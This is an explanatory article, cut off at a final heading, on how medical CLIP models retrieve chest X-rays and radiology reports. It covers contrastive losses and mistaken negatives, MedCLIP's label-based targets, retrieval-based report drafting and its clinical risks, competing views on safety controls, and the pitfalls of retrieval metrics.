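# Safety risks of medical CLIP models used to retrieve radiology images and reports

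## How medical CLIP models retrieve radiology images and reports

A medical CLIP model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Developers train them on medical data until matching images and texts receive similar lists. These models are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Because the lists from both encoders can be compared, a user can search for radiology reports with a chest X-ray, or for X-rays with a typed phrase such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung).

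Hospital archives hold millions of images, most with a free-text report but no structured labels, so an ordinary database query finds little. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for a search that works without labels: assembling research datasets, teaching radiologists from cases, and showing clinicians similar earlier patients. Other groups go further and use the retrieved text to write a new patient's report, which creates a safety risk because what a radiologist wrote about one patient may not be true of another.

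### From a study to a ranked list

A chest X-ray study is one examination of one patient. It usually contains a frontal view and often a lateral one, and the radiologist writes a single report for the whole study. In the findings section, the radiologist goes through the anatomy and records what is present, such as an opacity at the base of the right lung or a slightly enlarged heart, and what is absent, such as a pleural effusion. The impression section gives the conclusion, often in only a line or two, such as "right lower lobe pneumonia". Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, call impressions "lossy summaries". If a gallery (the stored collection that the system searches) holds only impressions, it lacks much of what the radiologist checked and found normal.

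Suppose a patient's frontal X-ray has just arrived and the gallery contains old reports. The image encoder turns the X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. In BiomedCLIP, a widely used medical CLIP model, this encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and the embedding has 512 numbers. The text encoder, PubMedBERT, has already produced an embedding of the same length for every report in the gallery, so only the new image needs encoding at search time. The system compares the image embedding *v* with each report embedding *t* by cosine similarity:

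$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The score runs from -1 to 1 and depends on the directions of the two embeddings, not their lengths. The system sorts the gallery by this score and returns the K highest-scoring items, the "top K". Liang, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval*, run this step with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, and return each hit with its score and stored label. Each entry in their gallery is the average of an image embedding and its report's embedding, so one index can serve both image and text queries.

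A medical CLIP model uses a single number to score how well an X-ray and a report match. A report can score well because it matches on the heart, the tubes and the lung volumes, even if it is wrong about the one finding that matters, and the score doesn't show which parts matched. The search always returns K items, even when the gallery contains nothing suitable.

The example above is image-to-report search. In text-to-image search, a user types a phrase, the text encoder embeds it, and the system searches a gallery of images. Image-to-image search needs only the image encoder. It finds X-rays whose embeddings are close to the query's, and the user then reads the reports or outcomes attached to them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a generative model receives the top K items to use in its answer, and the user may see the answer without the items.

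### The archives and their labels

Much of the research uses three public collections. MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, contains 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,827 studies, with their free-text reports. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, contains over 220,000 chest X-rays with 14 labels each, and Stanford first released it without the reports. Open-I, from the US National Library of Medicine, contains 7,470 images from 3,955 studies, with reports.

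CheXpert is also the name of a program that reads a report and fills in the same 14 labels: 12 kinds of abnormality, a label for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". Each label takes one of four values. Erez and colleagues counted how often each value occurs across all images and labels in MIMIC-CXR:

| Value | Typical wording for effusion | Share of label slots |
|---|---|---|
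| Present | "moderate right effusion" | 12.00% |
| Absent | "no pleural effusion" | 4.72% |
| Uncertain | "possible small effusion" | 2.13% |
| Unmentioned | nothing about the pleura | 81.13% |

The last row is a problem throughout this field. Radiologists do not list every disease a patient lacks, so an unmentioned finding is probably absent, but this is unconfirmed. Anyone who trains or tests a retrieval model on these labels has to decide what a blank label means. Erez and colleagues treat blanks as unknown in training. If they had coded blanks as absent, an X-ray with confirmed edema (fluid in the lung tissue) would have conflicted with every X-ray whose report did not mention edema.

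### The standard loss and its mistaken negatives

Developers usually train the encoders with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. They draw a batch of *N* image-report pairs, encode everything, and compute the cosine similarity of every image with every report. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss in the two-way form that Liang and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}-\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(t_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}\right]$$

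The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to image *i*'s own report among all the reports in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to report *i*'s own image among all the images. The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly, so each fraction is 1/*N* and the loss is log *N*, about 4.85 for a batch of 128. Training lowers the loss by pulling each image towards its own report and pushing it away from the other *N* - 1.

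Pushing an image away from the other captions in its batch does little harm on web data, because a caption for a photograph of a cat seldom fits the other photographs. But thousands of chest X-ray patients have clear lungs and a normal heart, and their radiologists describe them in nearly the same words. The loss still pushes one patient's image away from another patient's report, even when the report is entirely true of the image. Researchers call such a pair a "false negative", but in medicine that term means a missed disease, so "mistaken negative" is clearer. Ketabi, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* that these pairs make the encoders separate cases that ought to stay close, so the embedding space loses clinical similarities between patients.

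Gao and colleagues measured how common this is. They drew 1,000 training batches from MIMIC-CXR at each of two batch sizes and counted, for a given sentence, how many images from other studies it fitted:

| Sentence | Mistaken negatives, batch of 128 | Mistaken negatives, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| "No lung opacity" | 84.9 (66.8%) | 686.3 (67.1%) |
| "Lung opacity" | 13.7 (10.8%) | 111.2 (10.9%) |
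| "Fracture" | 2.1 (1.6%) | 17.2 (1.7%) |

The counts are based on 13 coarse labels that do not separate left from right, so a stricter definition of "fits" would lower the counts somewhat. But for the most common normal statements, most of the image-text pairs that the loss treats as mismatches are actually correct matches.

The same paper explains how this affects training. Let *m* be the number of texts in the batch that are true of an image, including its own report. A model that has captured only the clinical facts should score all *m* equally, so its probability for the paired text is at most 1/*m* and its loss is at least log *m*. The same holds from text to image. For "no lung opacity" in a batch of 128, *m* is about 86 and log *m* is about 4.45. Clinical content can therefore lower the loss on that sentence from 4.85 to 4.45. Any further drop has to come from cues that distinguish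 equally true pairings, such as a radiologist's phrasing, a marker at the edge of the film or a medical device.

Gao and colleagues tracked how often a model's similarity map for "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) peaked inside the box that radiologists had drawn around the abnormality. The rate fell from 39.4% at the model's best checkpoint to 21.3% by the end of training, even though the loss kept improving. Over the same period, the map drifted towards markers and devices.

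Larger batches make matters worse. At the start of training one can split each update into a part that raises all the true texts together and a part that singles out the paired one. With *B* items in the batch, the ratio of their squared sizes is

$$\frac{\text{singling out the paired text}}{\text{raising all true texts}}=\frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

For *B* = 128 and *m* = 86, the ratio is roughly 259 to 1. It is much smaller for rare findings, but it grows with the batch size, and at a batch of 1,024, models trained with the standard loss learned almost nothing in their experiments. To test whether overlap between reports was enough to cause this, without anything peculiar to X-rays, they built an artificial dataset of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders with template reports ("The sphere has small size"), and both failures appeared again. This is good evidence that overlap is the cause, but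 they measured classification and localisation, so a retrieval system could suffer more or less than those figures suggest.

### MedCLIP's soft targets

*MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential attempt to remove mistaken negatives. It first dropped the requirement that images and texts come in pairs. Many collections have images with labels but no reports, and the standard loss cannot use them. If labels are enough to judge whether an image and a sentence agree, any image can be combined with any sentence. Two image-text pairs, three extra images and three extra sentences then give 5 × 5 = 25 combinations instead of 2. The researchers could therefore train on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together.

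The labels come from the text by machine. The developers split reports into sentences and run MetaMap, a program that finds medical terms in text and maps them to a standard vocabulary. They keep 14 finding types, the same 14 that CheXpert uses. Every sentence gets a vector with 14 positions, 1 where the finding occurs and 0 elsewhere (a "multi-hot" vector), and every image gets one from its diagnostic labels. The agreement between an image and a sentence is the cosine of the two label vectors:

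$$s=\frac{l_{img}\cdot l_{txt}}{\|l_{img}\|\,\|l_{txt}\|}$$

For an image with effusion and cardiomegaly and a sentence that mentions only effusion, *s* is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It is 1 when the label sets are identical and 0 when they share no labels.

MedCLIP then converts these agreements into targets. For image *i* and text *j* in a batch,

$$y_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad \hat y_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\hat s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

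where ŝ is the cosine similarity of the actual embeddings and τ starts at 0.07. The semantic matching loss is the cross-entropy between the target *y* and the prediction ŷ, averaged over both directions. It is lowest when the two agree. Where InfoNCE has a target of 1 for the paired report and 0 for the rest, MedCLIP spreads the target over the whole batch according to label agreement.

The softmax target can give most of its weight to texts that do not match the image. Wang and colleagues trained with batches of 100. Suppose 10 texts in such a batch fully match an image's labels (*s* = 1) and the other 90 do not match at all (*s* = 0). The softmax denominator is then 10*e* + 90, or about 117.2. Each matching text gets a target of 2.718/117.2, about 0.023, and each non-matching text gets 1/117.2, about 0.0085. Together, the 10 matching texts receive 23% of the target and the 90 non-matching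 texts receive 77%. A target split equally among the matching texts would give each of them 0.1 and the others nothing.

The reason is that the formula for *y* has no temperature. Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, no text can ever get more than *e*, about 2.7, times the target of another. The formula for ŷ does have a temperature, and with τ at 0.07 the prediction reproduces a ratio of 2.7 once matching texts lie just 0.07 closer to the image in cosine similarity than non-matching ones. If the encoders separate them any further, the loss goes up again. (Developers let τ change during training, so the exact gap can move.)

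This arithmetic describes the printed formula and doesn't establish how the released MedCLIP model behaves, since code can depart from the equations in a paper. The README that Wang and colleagues publish with the software covers loading the trained weights and classifying images with them, but not the training loss. A small gap between scores can also be enough for retrieval, because ranking depends only on their order.

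Gao and colleagues found some evidence that MedCLIP's training targets help. They re-implemented MedCLIP's method with the same encoders, data and training schedule as the standard loss, and measured the area under the curve (AUC) for recognising findings in MIMIC-CXR without task-specific training. AUC is the chance, given here as a percentage, that the model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. MedCLIP's targets reached 77.4 at best and 77.2 at the end of training, against 68.2 and 66.5 for the standard loss on sentences. They had no advantage on CheXpert images, which come from a different hospital, scoring 80.9 against 82.1 for the standard loss.

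The fourteen labels also omit a finding's size and side. A trace of fluid on the left and a large effusion on the right have the same label vector, so the loss treats sentences about them as interchangeable. MedCLIP's training also mirrors half of the images left to right, which further weakens any link between the word "left" and a side of the chest. Wang and colleagues report that the label extraction sometimes misses negations and expressions of doubt. In their retrieval test, only about half of the top ten texts belonged to the query image's disease class. They described the model as not yet "amenable to practical use".

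Later methods are more selective about which pairs they push apart. *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding of Chest X-Ray* (Lian, 2026) relabels pairs from different patients one finding at a time. If both patients lack the finding, the pair counts as a match. If one has it and the other does not, the pair stays a negative. If either patient's status is unknown, the loss skips the pair. If both have the finding, the method compares its location and characteristics before deciding, which directly addresses the left-right problem. *SCCL-DT* (2026) masks suspect pairs without relabelling them as matches. Gao and colleagues count a sentence as correct for an image if everything it states agrees with the findings in that image's own report, and their best version reached an AUC of 81.6 on MIMIC-CXR.

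Ketabi and colleagues, who work on brain MRI, reduce the push according to how similar two reports are, but their formula, much like MedCLIP's, gives similar and unrelated reports nearly the same push. They intend the required separation to drop from the normal 0.5 to near 0 for near-identical reports. But they pass the similarities through a softmax without a temperature, over a batch of 16. If one report is identical to the query's and the other fourteen are unrelated (similarity 0), the required separation is about 0.42 for the identical report and about 0.47 for the unrelated ones.

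MedCLIP now serves mostly as a baseline. In 2026, researchers build on models including BiomedCLIP, trained on fifteen million image-text pairs from scientific articles, and CXR-CLIP, trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Erez and colleagues test both, and Liang and colleagues start from BiomedCLIP. Researchers also build on Microsoft's BioViL-T, which can consider a patient's earlier X-ray along with the current one, and Google's MedSigLIP, which replaces the softmax in InfoNCE with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair. This replacement does not remove mistaken negatives. When Gao and colleagues trained with this type of loss, performance again rose and then fell at a batch size of 128 and collapsed at 1,024.

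### From a retrieved text to a written report

CXR-RePaiR, which Endo and colleagues introduced in 2021, turned retrieval into a way of writing reports. Systems that generate a report word by word often produce medically inconsistent text. *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) presents CXR-RePaiR as an answer to that problem: it takes a report that a radiologist has already written. The developers fine-tuned CLIP on MIMIC-CXR, and for a new X-ray *x* the system outputs

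$$\hat p=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\; g(r)\cdot h(x)$$

where *R* is the collection of old reports, *g* the text encoder and *h* the image encoder. The draft is simply the highest-scoring report.

CXR-RePaiR can also search a pool of individual sentences and join the best *k* into a new report, where *k* is typically one to three. A whole report is coherent because one radiologist wrote it about one patient, but it can include statements that do not apply to the new patient. Retrieving single sentences avoids bringing in the rest of a report, but the sentences may come from several patients. CXR-RePaiR scores each sentence against the image and not against the other sentences, so the new report can repeat or contradict itself. Later comparisons, including those in *LaB-RAG* (2024) and *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval* (2025), ran CXR-RePaiR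 in its whole-report mode.

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) includes an example of an incorrect draft from CXR-RePaiR. The radiologist described increasing opacity at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia, along with a slightly enlarged heart and no pleural effusion. CXR-RePaiR returned text about cardiomegaly with a left pleural effusion and mild edema, and about "severe enlargement" of the heart that "may have progressed". Each phrase is competent radiological prose, but the draft omits the pneumonia, reports an effusion that isn't there, and describes possible progression since another patient's earlier X-ray.

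Later systems changed how reports are scored or added a language model to write them. X-REM, the system in the 2023 paper on image-text matching, adds an encoder that processes the image and report together, so the choice of report no longer depends only on comparing two separately computed embeddings. CXR-RePaiR-Gen uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) says that it retrieves impressions for the new X-ray and puts them into the prompt of a language model such as GPT-4, with instructions to write the report. The reported results for CXR-RePaiR-Gen used three retrieved samples per X-ray.

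### How a wrong result reaches a patient

A retrieval error affects patient care most directly when the retrieved text becomes the draft report. In the case above, a clinician who acted on the draft could withhold antibiotics from a patient with pneumonia and give diuretics for fluid that is not there. The only safeguard is the radiologist who signs the report, and a radiologist at the end of a long worklist could easily sign a fluent, professional draft that describes a plausible disease.

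If the system shows old reports beside the new image for reference, the radiologist still writes the new report and can check the old ones against the image. A retrieval error then affects the new report only by influencing the radiologist's judgement. A false suggestion may change how the radiologist reads an ambiguous shadow. An omission is harder to notice, because if none of the top K reports mentions a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall), nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

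In image-to-image search, two X-rays can have close embeddings because both patients have the same pacemaker or lay on the same kind of portable plate, even if their diseases differ. A clinician who assumes the current patient has the earlier patient's diagnosis, or is reassured by the earlier patient's good outcome, draws a conclusion that the images don't support.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system makes mistakes harder to catch because a language model combines the retrieved reports into new text. The model may merge a wrong impression with two correct ones in a paragraph that doesn't show which report each statement came from. To check the paragraph, the reader has to go back to the retrieved reports, which the interface may not show.

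Any harm from text-to-image search is usually delayed. For example, a researcher might search for "atelectasis and no pneumonia" (atelectasis is a partly collapsed lung), receive images of patients who have both, and add them to a teaching file or a training set. Trainees could then study wrong examples, or a classifier trained on that set could misread new patients' images at another hospital a year later, and its users could not trace the error back to the search.

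## Three views of what makes retrieval safe

Researchers disagree about what should prevent such errors, though many hold more than one of the following three views. Some rely on the retrieved text, because a radiologist wrote it and a reader can trace its source (the human-text view). Others think developers have trained the encoders on the wrong task (the training view). A third group would add controls around the encoders, such as a rule for when to return no result, a managed gallery and a human check (the controls view).

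### The human-text view

*Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, the X-REM paper, says the biggest advantage of retrieval is that human-written reports are guaranteed to be coherent. It adds that radiology reports contain a limited range of diagnoses, so a large gallery can cover whatever a new X-ray is likely to show. If both claims hold, the gallery almost always contains a suitable report, and the system only has to find it. On this view, earlier systems fell short because their similarity scores were too coarse to pick the best report.

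Two papers give some support to the claim about coverage. Endo, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, shrank the gallery that CXR-RePaiR searches and kept similar performance, which would be surprising if most patients needed a unique report. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RA-RRG*, broke the findings sections for 269,241 MIMIC-CXR images into short phrases such as "mild cardiomegaly". This produced 243,064 distinct phrases, at about seven per image, so each phrase appears roughly eight times on average. Findings do repeat, but even allowing for variant wordings, this set of phrases is far larger than a set of 14 labels. A gallery that covers every diagnosis may still lack a report with the right side, size or combination of findings.

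X-REM's developers also asked four radiologists to grade impressions for 60 studies, one image and one impression at a time, without telling them whether X-REM, CXR-RePaiR or the original radiologist had supplied the text. The graders marked each line from "no error" to "emergent error", the gravest grade. Counting each impression by its worst line gives:

| Source of the impression | Number graded | No error | Urgent or emergent error | Emergent error |
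|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-REM | 118 | 18% | 52% | 13% |
| CXR-RePaiR | 69 | 9% | 55% | 14% |
| Original radiologist | 53 | 34% | 36% | 6% |

Better selection doubled the share of flawless impressions but hardly changed the share with the most serious errors, although the samples are small. The last row is a problem for the human-text view, because the graders found fault with two thirds of the impressions that radiologists had written about these same X-rays. Some of that may reflect information the original radiologist had and the graders lacked. Still, it means that human authorship is a weak guarantee even before anyone reuses the text for another patient.

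The clearest measured benefit from retrieval comes from *X-TRA* (van Sonsbeek and Worring, 2023), a system that doesn't show the retrieved text to anyone. Chest X-rays look much alike as whole images and the signs of disease are small, so van Sonsbeek and Worring used disease labels to adapt CLIP's embeddings. For each new X-ray, the system finds ten similar cases in the training data. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each input, combines them with the X-ray, and a classifier then predicts the 14 labels. Retrieval raised the reported average AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, though a plain mean of the 14 per-label scores rises from 0.70 to 0.77. One label gained 0.21 and another lost 0.03. Other researchers had seen a similar improvement from adding synthetic X-rays to the training data, but van Sonsbeek and Worring prefer retrieval because its extra information comes from "the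 trusted dataset itself".

They also replaced the retrieved cases with random ones, and performance fell back to about the level without retrieval. So the gain came from relevant cases, and the classifier had learned to ignore irrelevant ones. The ability to ignore irrelevant cases doesn't carry over to a language model that simply receives old reports in its prompt. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) gave three retrieved reports to a general-purpose model that hadn't been trained to do this. In 76 of 100 studies, its draft contained a finding that was in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's own report.

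In 2026, researchers still argue for using human-written text, but with more conditions. Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval*, argue that limiting the output to sentences from real reports makes invented content less likely and avoids the need for a large generative model. They also criticize whole-report retrieval as rigid and say most systems ignore the patient's earlier X-rays and the reason for the examination. Their system, STAR3, uses both and picks a sentence for each region of the chest. If it classifies a region as normal, it searches only sentences that describe normal anatomy.

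*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes "clinically risky hallucinations and missed lesions" to whole-report retrieval, because an old report covers many regions and only some of its findings apply to the new patient. It retrieves one report as a template and separate phrases for each lesion that a detector has found. *RA-RRG* (Park and colleagues) retrieves only phrases, after a language model has removed comparisons with earlier examinations. Both methods retrieve less irrelevant text, but unlike whole-report retrieval they can't guarantee a coherent report, because a language model writes the final version from the retrieved fragments.

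AR-RRG goes further and uses other patients' diagnoses as evidence about the new one. It takes the *k* past X-rays most similar to the new image and computes, for each disease *d*,

$$p_d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_{i,d}$$

where *l* is 1 if past patient *i* had the disease and 0 otherwise. If six of ten similar patients had an effusion, *p* is 0.6. When *p* exceeds a set threshold, the system looks for a template that mentions effusion, even if its detector found none in the new image. Zhang and colleagues designed this step to recover lesions that the detector missed. It is only as safe as the assumption that X-rays with close embeddings show the same diseases.

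Another advantage of retrieved text is that a reader can check its source. The system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) must cite the past cases behind each draft, and its drafts contained 87% of the expected citations. That figure counts citation markers and doesn't measure accuracy, since a correctly cited sentence can be false of the new patient. Samanta acknowledges this, and no radiologist reviewed the drafts. The system also produces no draft when its best match scores too low, so Samanta's argument for safety relies on controls as well as on human-written text.

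### The training view

Erez and colleagues trace the problem to an "objective mismatch" between training encoders to match an image to its own report and using them to answer clinical queries. A report contains dozens of details, and a model can often match it to its image without understanding all of them. If an unusual device and a rib fracture already single out the report, the model gains little from learning whether the report affirms or denies cardiomegaly. But a user who types "pleural effusion but no cardiomegaly" supplies no other details, so the model has to rely on a distinction it may not have learned.

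On this view, a larger archive won't help much because the system will still retrieve poor matches from it, and a higher score in exact-pair retrieval won't show that the problem is fixed. Erez and colleagues conclude that training must cover how a report asserts a finding as well as which findings it mentions. Their method treats two captions as agreeing when both say consolidation is absent, and its loss pushes an image away from captions that contradict its own.

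Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, make a related argument about affirmation bias, the tendency to treat "no effusion" much like "effusion". Radiologists can often describe an absent finding in positive terms, such as "normal heart size" for "no cardiomegaly", so the researchers test each model on the same X-ray and multiple-choice question in both wordings. If a model answers correctly only in the positive wording, the image encoder has probably captured the necessary information, and the error comes from how the model handles the text. All seven medical models they tested did worse on the negative wording. Two radiologists reviewed the pairs, but not all are exact equivalents. For instance, "aerated alveoli are seen" stands in for "no pneumonia is seen", but a lung without pneumonia can be poorly aerated for other reasons.

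Abbasi and colleagues infer that more of the usual data will not remove the bias, since these models had already trained on large medical collections. They also point out that radiologists often deny only part of a finding. "No large pleural effusion" does not rule out a small one, so training examples that only mark a disease as present or absent would miss the distinction. Their remedy adjusts only a small set of parameters added to the model. They present this as a practical way to update models already in use, where computing power and regulation make full retraining difficult.

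The argument also applies to searches that start from an X-ray, because the gallery reports often state that a finding is absent, and the text encoder has to embed these statements correctly. Supporters of retrieving human-written text accept much of this. X-REM's developers trained their matching score on image-report pairs whose labels differ only slightly, and van Sonsbeek and Worring trained on disease labels. But most labels in MIMIC-CXR are blank, so training on them gives a model few confirmed absences from which to learn what "no" means.

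### The controls view

Some searches will have no good answer, however good the encoders become. *MedProbCLIP* (Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary embeddings produce overconfident scores and cannot express uncertainty about a match. It calls for retrieval systems that report calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that agrees with how often they are right, and abstain on uncertain cases. Because it retrains the encoders to do this, it also belongs with the view that safety comes from training.

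Idoko and colleagues focus on the gallery, which they want hospitals to treat as clinical infrastructure because its contents, especially its share of normal studies, affect what the system writes about patients. They are most worried about hospitals with few radiologists, which have the most to gain from automated drafts but may have only a few hundred old reports to search. The assumption that a gallery covers every likely diagnosis is least likely to hold there, and someone would have to test it at each site.

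A gallery also holds confidential records. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that security staff manage access and audit logs, while human factors specialists test whether users can detect errors. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls for a way to delete stored representations and warns that a sufficiently specific description can identify a patient even when the system has not kept the case. The warning concerns systems that learn from clinicians' corrections, but it applies equally to stored embeddings and reports.

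Other proposals rely on monitoring the system while it runs. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes software that checks each use of a model against approved limits. A model can be restricted or suspended if clinicians repeatedly override it or its performance drops. According to the paper, such software cannot make an unvalidated model safe or remove distribution shift.

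Human review has limits too. *ClinGuard* (2026), another proposed governance framework, notes that reviewers can catch unsafe suggestions only while they are paying attention, and that they are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes. The paper reports running the framework on past records and claims no benefit in live care. Papers on controls around the model typically offer detailed designs and sensible reasoning, but they do not show that patients come to less harm.

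### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions on six questions. No single author makes all of them, but they follow from the arguments above.

| Question | Human-text view | Training view | Controls view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do retrieval scores track clinical correctness? | Well enough to find a usable report | Only if training and tests reward correct findings | Not well enough to trust for one patient |
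| Does training repair negation? | It helps, but readers can see the "no" for themselves | Yes, with examples made for the purpose | Partly, so something else must catch the remaining errors |
| Do readers notice a report that does not fit? | Usually, because they can check the source | Sometimes, so it is better to prevent the error | Not reliably, without help from the software and workflow |
| Does performance carry over to new settings? | Yes, if the gallery covers the new patients | Yes, if the encoders learned findings and not local cues | Only local testing and monitoring can tell |
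| Is the system's confidence usable? | Yes, a low score marks a poor match | Only after training for it | It has to be, or abstention will not work |
| Can hospitals protect their archives? | They must, since trust rests on the source | Better encoders do not settle this | Yes, with access rules, logs and deletion |

Researchers who trust retrieved cases still differ on how well retrieval works on X-rays from new sources. Endo and colleagues describe CXR-RePaiR's reports as clinically accurate on data from outside its training hospital, based on an average F1 score of 0.352. F1 combines precision with the share of findings recovered, and perfect reports would score 1. Van Sonsbeek and Worring found that their method transferred poorly to X-rays from other collections.

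Whether readers catch the system's errors has the widest consequences, because both the human-text view and the controls view depend on it. If radiologists routinely sign drafts that describe another patient, being able to inspect the source helps little, and the last of the controls has failed too. Better training and any abstention rule that stops a draft before anyone reads it would then have to prevent nearly all the errors.

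## Do retrieval scores measure clinical correctness?

Researchers usually score retrieval by checking either whether the system found the report that a radiologist wrote for the query X-ray or whether the results share diagnostic labels with that X-ray. Both checks are easy to run because the archive already contains the pairs and software can extract the labels. But they often give conflicting results for the same model, and neither establishes that a retrieved report accurately describes the patient.

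### One list of results, two scores

Exact-pair retrieval counts only the query's own report as correct. For *N* query images, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank of image *i*'s own report,

$$\text{Recall@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[r_i\le K]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the report is among the first *K* results and 0 otherwise. Ranking a gallery of *M* reports at random gives an average score of *K*/*M*, so the score is hard to interpret without the gallery's size.

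Label-based scoring looks at every result *c<sub>k</sub>* returned for a query *q*:

$$\text{Precision@}K=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{rel}(q,c_k)$$

Here rel is 1 if the result's labels satisfy a rule, which varies between papers, and 0 otherwise. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for evaluating radiology text, counts a report as relevant if it shares at least one label with the query. Erez and colleagues require a result to meet every condition in a typed query.

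Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate right pleural effusion and nothing else abnormal, and the system returns these five reports:

| Rank | Retrieved report | Query's own report? | Shares a label? | True of the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Moderate effusion on the right. No pneumothorax." | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "Moderate right pleural effusion. Left tension pneumothorax." | No | Yes | No |
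| 3 | "Moderate left pleural effusion." | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | "Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | "Clear lungs. No effusion." | No | No | No |

For this query, Recall@3 is 0 and Precision@3 is 1. With five results, Recall@5 is 1 and Precision@5 is 0.8, although only two of the five reports describe the patient correctly. Exact-pair scoring marks the first report wrong even though it fully agrees with the fourth. Label-based scoring accepts the second report, and a clinician who acted on it could put a needle into the healthy side of the chest. A stricter rule that compares all the positive labels would reject the second report but still accept the third, because the 14 CheXpert labels do not record which side a finding is on.

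### MedCLIP's two results

Wang and colleagues used label-based scoring for MedCLIP. They took 1,000 CheXpert images, 200 for each of five findings, and built the gallery from 200 MIMIC-CXR sentences per finding. No image had its own report in the gallery, so exact-pair scoring was impossible. MedCLIP reached a Precision@10 of 0.50, where random picks would give 0.20. The original CLIP scored 0.19, and GLoRIA, an earlier medical model, scored 0.46.

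GLoRIA's precision was slightly higher than MedCLIP's for the first result alone, at 0.47 against 0.45. MedCLIP's precision rose as the list grew longer, the reverse of what a user would expect, so its top result was no safer a choice than the tenth. Wang and colleagues also found that many sentences of the right class had fairly low similarity scores.

Deanda, Masupalli and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval*, used exact-pair scoring, which counts only an X-ray's own report as a correct match. They removed studies without a findings or impression section from the MIMIC-CXR validation set, which left 994 reports and 1,770 X-rays. MedCLIP ranked the correct report in the top five for 1.19% of the X-rays, or about 21 of them. Random ranking would do so for 0.50%, or about 9. CXR-RePaiR reached 14.76% and CXR-CLIP 48.56%.

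Both MedCLIP results can hold, because a model can capture some information about findings and still fail almost every exact-pair query. In a gallery of 1,000 reports in five equal classes, a model that finds the right class half the time but cannot tell the reports within a class apart would have a precision of 0.50. Its first five results would contain, on average, 2.5 of the 200 reports in the right class, so the probability that they include the query's own report would be 2.5/200, or 1.25%. Even a model that always found the right class would reach only 2.5%. The 1.25% is close to MedCLIP's 1.19% partly by luck, since the 994 reports do not fall into five equal classes.

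Deanda and colleagues suspect that MedCLIP does badly because its developers separated images from their reports and matched them again by label. *CXR-CLIP* (2023) had already given this explanation for why MedCLIP "almost lost the ability to retrieve". It fits MedCLIP's loss, which does not reward the model for ranking an image's own report above another with the same labels. It is still a hypothesis, because Deanda and colleagues compared released models that differ in architecture, data and training. Text length is another possible cause, because Wang and colleagues trained MedCLIP's text encoder on single sentences, whereas this test used whole reports.

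The comparison may also overstate CXR-RePaiR's performance. X-REM's developers say they followed Endo and colleagues in combining MIMIC-CXR's training and validation sets for training. If the released CXR-RePaiR weights were trained this way, the model had already trained on the pairs in this test.

CXR-CLIP's much higher recall does not make its wrong results safer. Gao and colleagues showed that a model trained with the standard loss can pick out a paired report by the radiologist's phrasing or a marker on the film. Other results also suggest that exact-pair scores depend partly on style. Adding images that had labels but no reports to CXR-CLIP's training data tended to improve classification but worsened exact-pair retrieval. In *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025), several CLIP models improved little or got worse on MIMIC-CXR after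 extra training on another hospital's reports, probably because the format and style differed.

### Covering part of the X-ray

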